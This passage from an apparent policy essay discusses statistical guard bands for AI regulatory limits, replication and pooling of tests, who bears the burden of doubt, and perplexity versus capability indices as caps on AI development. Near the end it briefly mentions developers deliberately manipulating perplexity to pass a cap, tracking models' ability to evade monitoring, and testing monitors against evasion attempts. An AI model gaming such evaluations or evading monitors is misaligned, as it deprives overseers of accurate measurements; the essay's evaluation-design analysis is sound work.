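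The company could try again with 656 problems and 15 answers to each, spread over five prompts. With the illustrative variances used earlier for planning, the standard error would be about 1.0 point. If the lead were still 3 points, the upper bound would be 4.7 and the company would qualify. This calculation leaves out variation between training seeds because the rule concerns two finished models. If the company instead claimed that *recipe* B adds less than 5 points, it would have to include that variation. With three seeds per recipe, the upper bound would be at least 5.3, so the claim would fail.

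Different kinds of replication catch different errors. Recalculating the score from saved answers can reveal mistakes in extraction and arithmetic. Rerunning the same questions can also reveal an unusual server setting or a lucky run. Only a test on new questions can show that the model was trained on the old ones or that the developer tuned its prompts to them. New questions are worth the expense when the result will be used for a legal threshold.

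### Clearing a limit by a margin

Suppose a regulator requires a model to fulfil no more than 20% of a defined class of dangerous requests. The test has a standard error of 2.5 points, which takes roughly 200 to 250 independent requests. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors:

17% + 1.645 × 2.5 = 21.1%

14% + 1.645 × 2.5 = 18.1%.

Both scores are below the limit, but only the 14% shows compliance. The highest passing score is 15.9%, so the guard band is 4.1 points wide. A score of 17% doesn't show a breach either, because by the same standard that would take a score above 24.1%. Between 15.9% and 24.1%, the test is inconclusive, and the rule has to state what happens then. (A fixed standard error keeps the example simple. With few requests or scores near zero, the regulator should use a Wilson or exact bound.)

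The 5% error rate holds only if the company gets one attempt. A company whose model is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The company therefore has to register every attempt.

Replication also needs a rule for combining the results. A model with a true rate of 14% passes a single test 77% of the time. Requiring it to pass two independent tests would cut that to 60%. Pooling the two tests instead lowers the standard error to 1.8 points and raises the highest passing score to 17.1%, so the same model passes 96% of the time. Before pooling, the reviewer should check that the two scores agree and investigate any gap of more than about 7 points, which would be hard to explain by chance.

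### Who should bear the doubt

Guard bands can protect either side. German police subtract 3 km/h from a speed camera's reading (3% at speeds above 100 km/h) before they fine a driver, which protects the driver. Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, the margin counts against whoever makes the claim. A supplier has to show that a part is inside the limit by a margin, and a customer who rejects it has to show that it is outside by a margin.

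The choice has large consequences in the 20% example. The table gives the chance that a model stays on the market after one test under each of three rules.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Company must show compliance (score up to 15.9%) | Score must be below 20% | Regulator must show a breach (score above 24.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 77% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 17% | 33% | 88% | Over 99% |
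| 20% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 22% | 1% | 21% | 80% |
| 25% | Less than 1% | 2% | 36% |

Which column to use depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. If wrongly clearing a model is R times as bad as wrongly holding one back, the regulator should clear it only when the probability that it exceeds the limit is below 1 / (1 + R). The usual 5% threshold corresponds to R = 19. If all true rates were about equally plausible before the test, a model that scores 17% has a 12% chance of being over the limit. Clearing it would be reasonable if wrongly clearing it were up to about eight times as bad as wrongly holding it back. That ratio seems far too low for a model that might help somebody make a pandemic virus, but it may be too high for one that sometimes gives poor legal advice.

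Incentives are a second reason to resolve doubt against the company when the stakes are high. The company has the model, the data and usually the larger budget, and it gains from testing more if it has to show compliance. With four times as many requests, the model with a true rate of 14% would pass almost every time. If the regulator had to show a breach from the company's own test, the company would gain from making that test less precise. Doubling the standard error to 5 points would raise a model's chance of passing from 36% to 74% if its true rate were 25%.

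A regulator should build in caution only once, though. If it set the limit at 20% because it believes harm begins at 30%, the limit already includes a margin, and adding a wide guard band could needlessly keep useful models off the market. The cost of extra testing would also fall hardest on small developers. The regulator should therefore publish both the guard band and its reasons for the limit.

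### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, contains a proposal that is a good test of this standard. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The post suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

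The idea came from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI abilities come mostly from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so a measure of prediction should track them. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next).

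Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

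Random error is probably the smallest problem with this measure. Every token contributes a continuous score, which together provide far more information than 164 right-or-wrong answers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that measuring models by ability instead of loss gave noisier results, so they trained several seeds to compensate. Progress is also fast compared with any likely error. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. At that rate, an error of 0.01 equals about three weeks of progress.

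The speed is less certain, because the steep part of the trend comes from less than a year of models. All the scores are also measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits this set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Models trained on more code would do better on code without necessarily being more capable in general. A first-level report would have to give the number of separate files or projects in the test as well as the number of tokens, since tokens in the same file are far from independent.

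Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 300. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is easy. It doesn't remove differences in training data, which is why Patel and Han decided against comparing their models by loss on a fixed text.

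On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve and a reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. A summary on a Japanese news site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift it by changing the training or the format of the test, and a cap could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan compares loss with an overall capability index called AECI:

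| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. These scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on a similar index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If AECI is about as precise, the gap between 130 and 133 may be noise, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is not.

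If a limit of 155 on the index had a guard band, Gemini 3 Pro's score would be below the limit but wouldn't show compliance, because the same interval extends above 158.

We can partly measure how much a cap on perplexity would miss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, fitted a trend to 19 open reasoning models, adjusting loss for differences in how they split text. At a constant loss, their scores on Epoch's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the open-model frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Nineteen models from overlapping developers are weak evidence for such a forecast, and a cap would give companies a reason to put more effort into improvements it didn't limit. Ivanov did find similar results when testing on code or ordinary web text, which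 makes Ord's worry less pressing.

A company could also raise its model's perplexity on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. No guard band can account for deliberate manipulation, so an outside tester would need to run the model on text the company had never seen and know how the company trained it.

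Loss is therefore a good candidate for first-level reporting, and every company could publish it, but it isn't ready to trigger a legal duty on its own. Oaoage reports that Anthropic favours tracking several quantities, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several quantities should measure the danger better, but it first requires a rule for combining them. If a model had to clear three independent limits and had a 77% chance of clearing each, it would clear all three only 46% of the time.

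Some of these quantities are also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the last of them. METR had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. A reviewer can meet the third level under such terms, but the public has to trust the reviewer.

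Lifting a limit would take more evidence than applying one. Pachocki would let companies exceed a limit once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. To show they had reached it, companies would need evidence that their monitors rarely miss dangerous behaviour. Establishing an error rate that low takes many independent attempts to evade the monitors.

### Objections to a stricter standard

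Companies can't train their largest models several times just to measure seed variation, and no sensible rule would require them to. The seed matters when a company claims that a training *method* makes models safe, or that the next version will be safe because it uses the same method. It doesn't matter for most legal duties, which concern a finished model. Safety training usually costs far less than the original training, so a company can repeat it with several seeds to catch variation like that in Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned models. For methods applied during the original training, repeated runs of smaller models are the best available evidence, and the company should state that it trained the large model with only one seed.

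The cost and delay of repeated testing is a more serious difficulty. For automated tests, much of the cost falls on models close to the limit. With a limit of 20%, these are the numbers of independent requests that give a model an 80% chance of showing compliance:

| True rate | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80 |
| 14% | 250 |
| 17% | 1,050 |
| 19% | 9,800 |

A company with a model at 19% would probably do better to spend the money on a better safeguard than on testing. This objection to testing is much stronger for studies with people. By the time the results of the $1.9 million laboratory trial with novices came out, newer models had replaced the ones it tested, and nobody could repeat such a trial before every release. In such cases a regulator has to decide on incomplete evidence, and can make its permission or restrictions temporary, with a date by which better data is due.

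Precise numbers can also give false confidence in a bad test. Suppose the grader in the 20% example misses a tenth of the dangerous answers. A measured rate of 14% then implies a true rate of 15.6%, and the upper bound rises from 18.1% to 20.1%, so the model no longer passes. A statistical standard can require a measured error rate for the grader and a trial on a model known to have the ability being tested. But the critics are right that it can't establish that a test measures the right thing. If a regulator has to choose, it should prefer a rough measure of the real danger to an exact measure of something else.

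The last objection, a political one, is that requiring too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay action, and AI companies hold much of the evidence governments would need. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to make companies produce it. Bommasani, Li and others, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), also argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it.

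The best reply is that the graded standard applies to results cited under a rule, and a legislature doesn't need a replicated experiment to pass one. It can require companies to report their tests because nobody yet knows how large a risk is. The recitals of the EU's Code likewise invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment. Under a rule, one worrying result should be enough to trigger a short-term duty to test further, but that duty should become permanent or end only after replication. The objection still holds against any version of the standard that protects a company until regulators have proof of harm from replicated tests, especially if only the company can run them.
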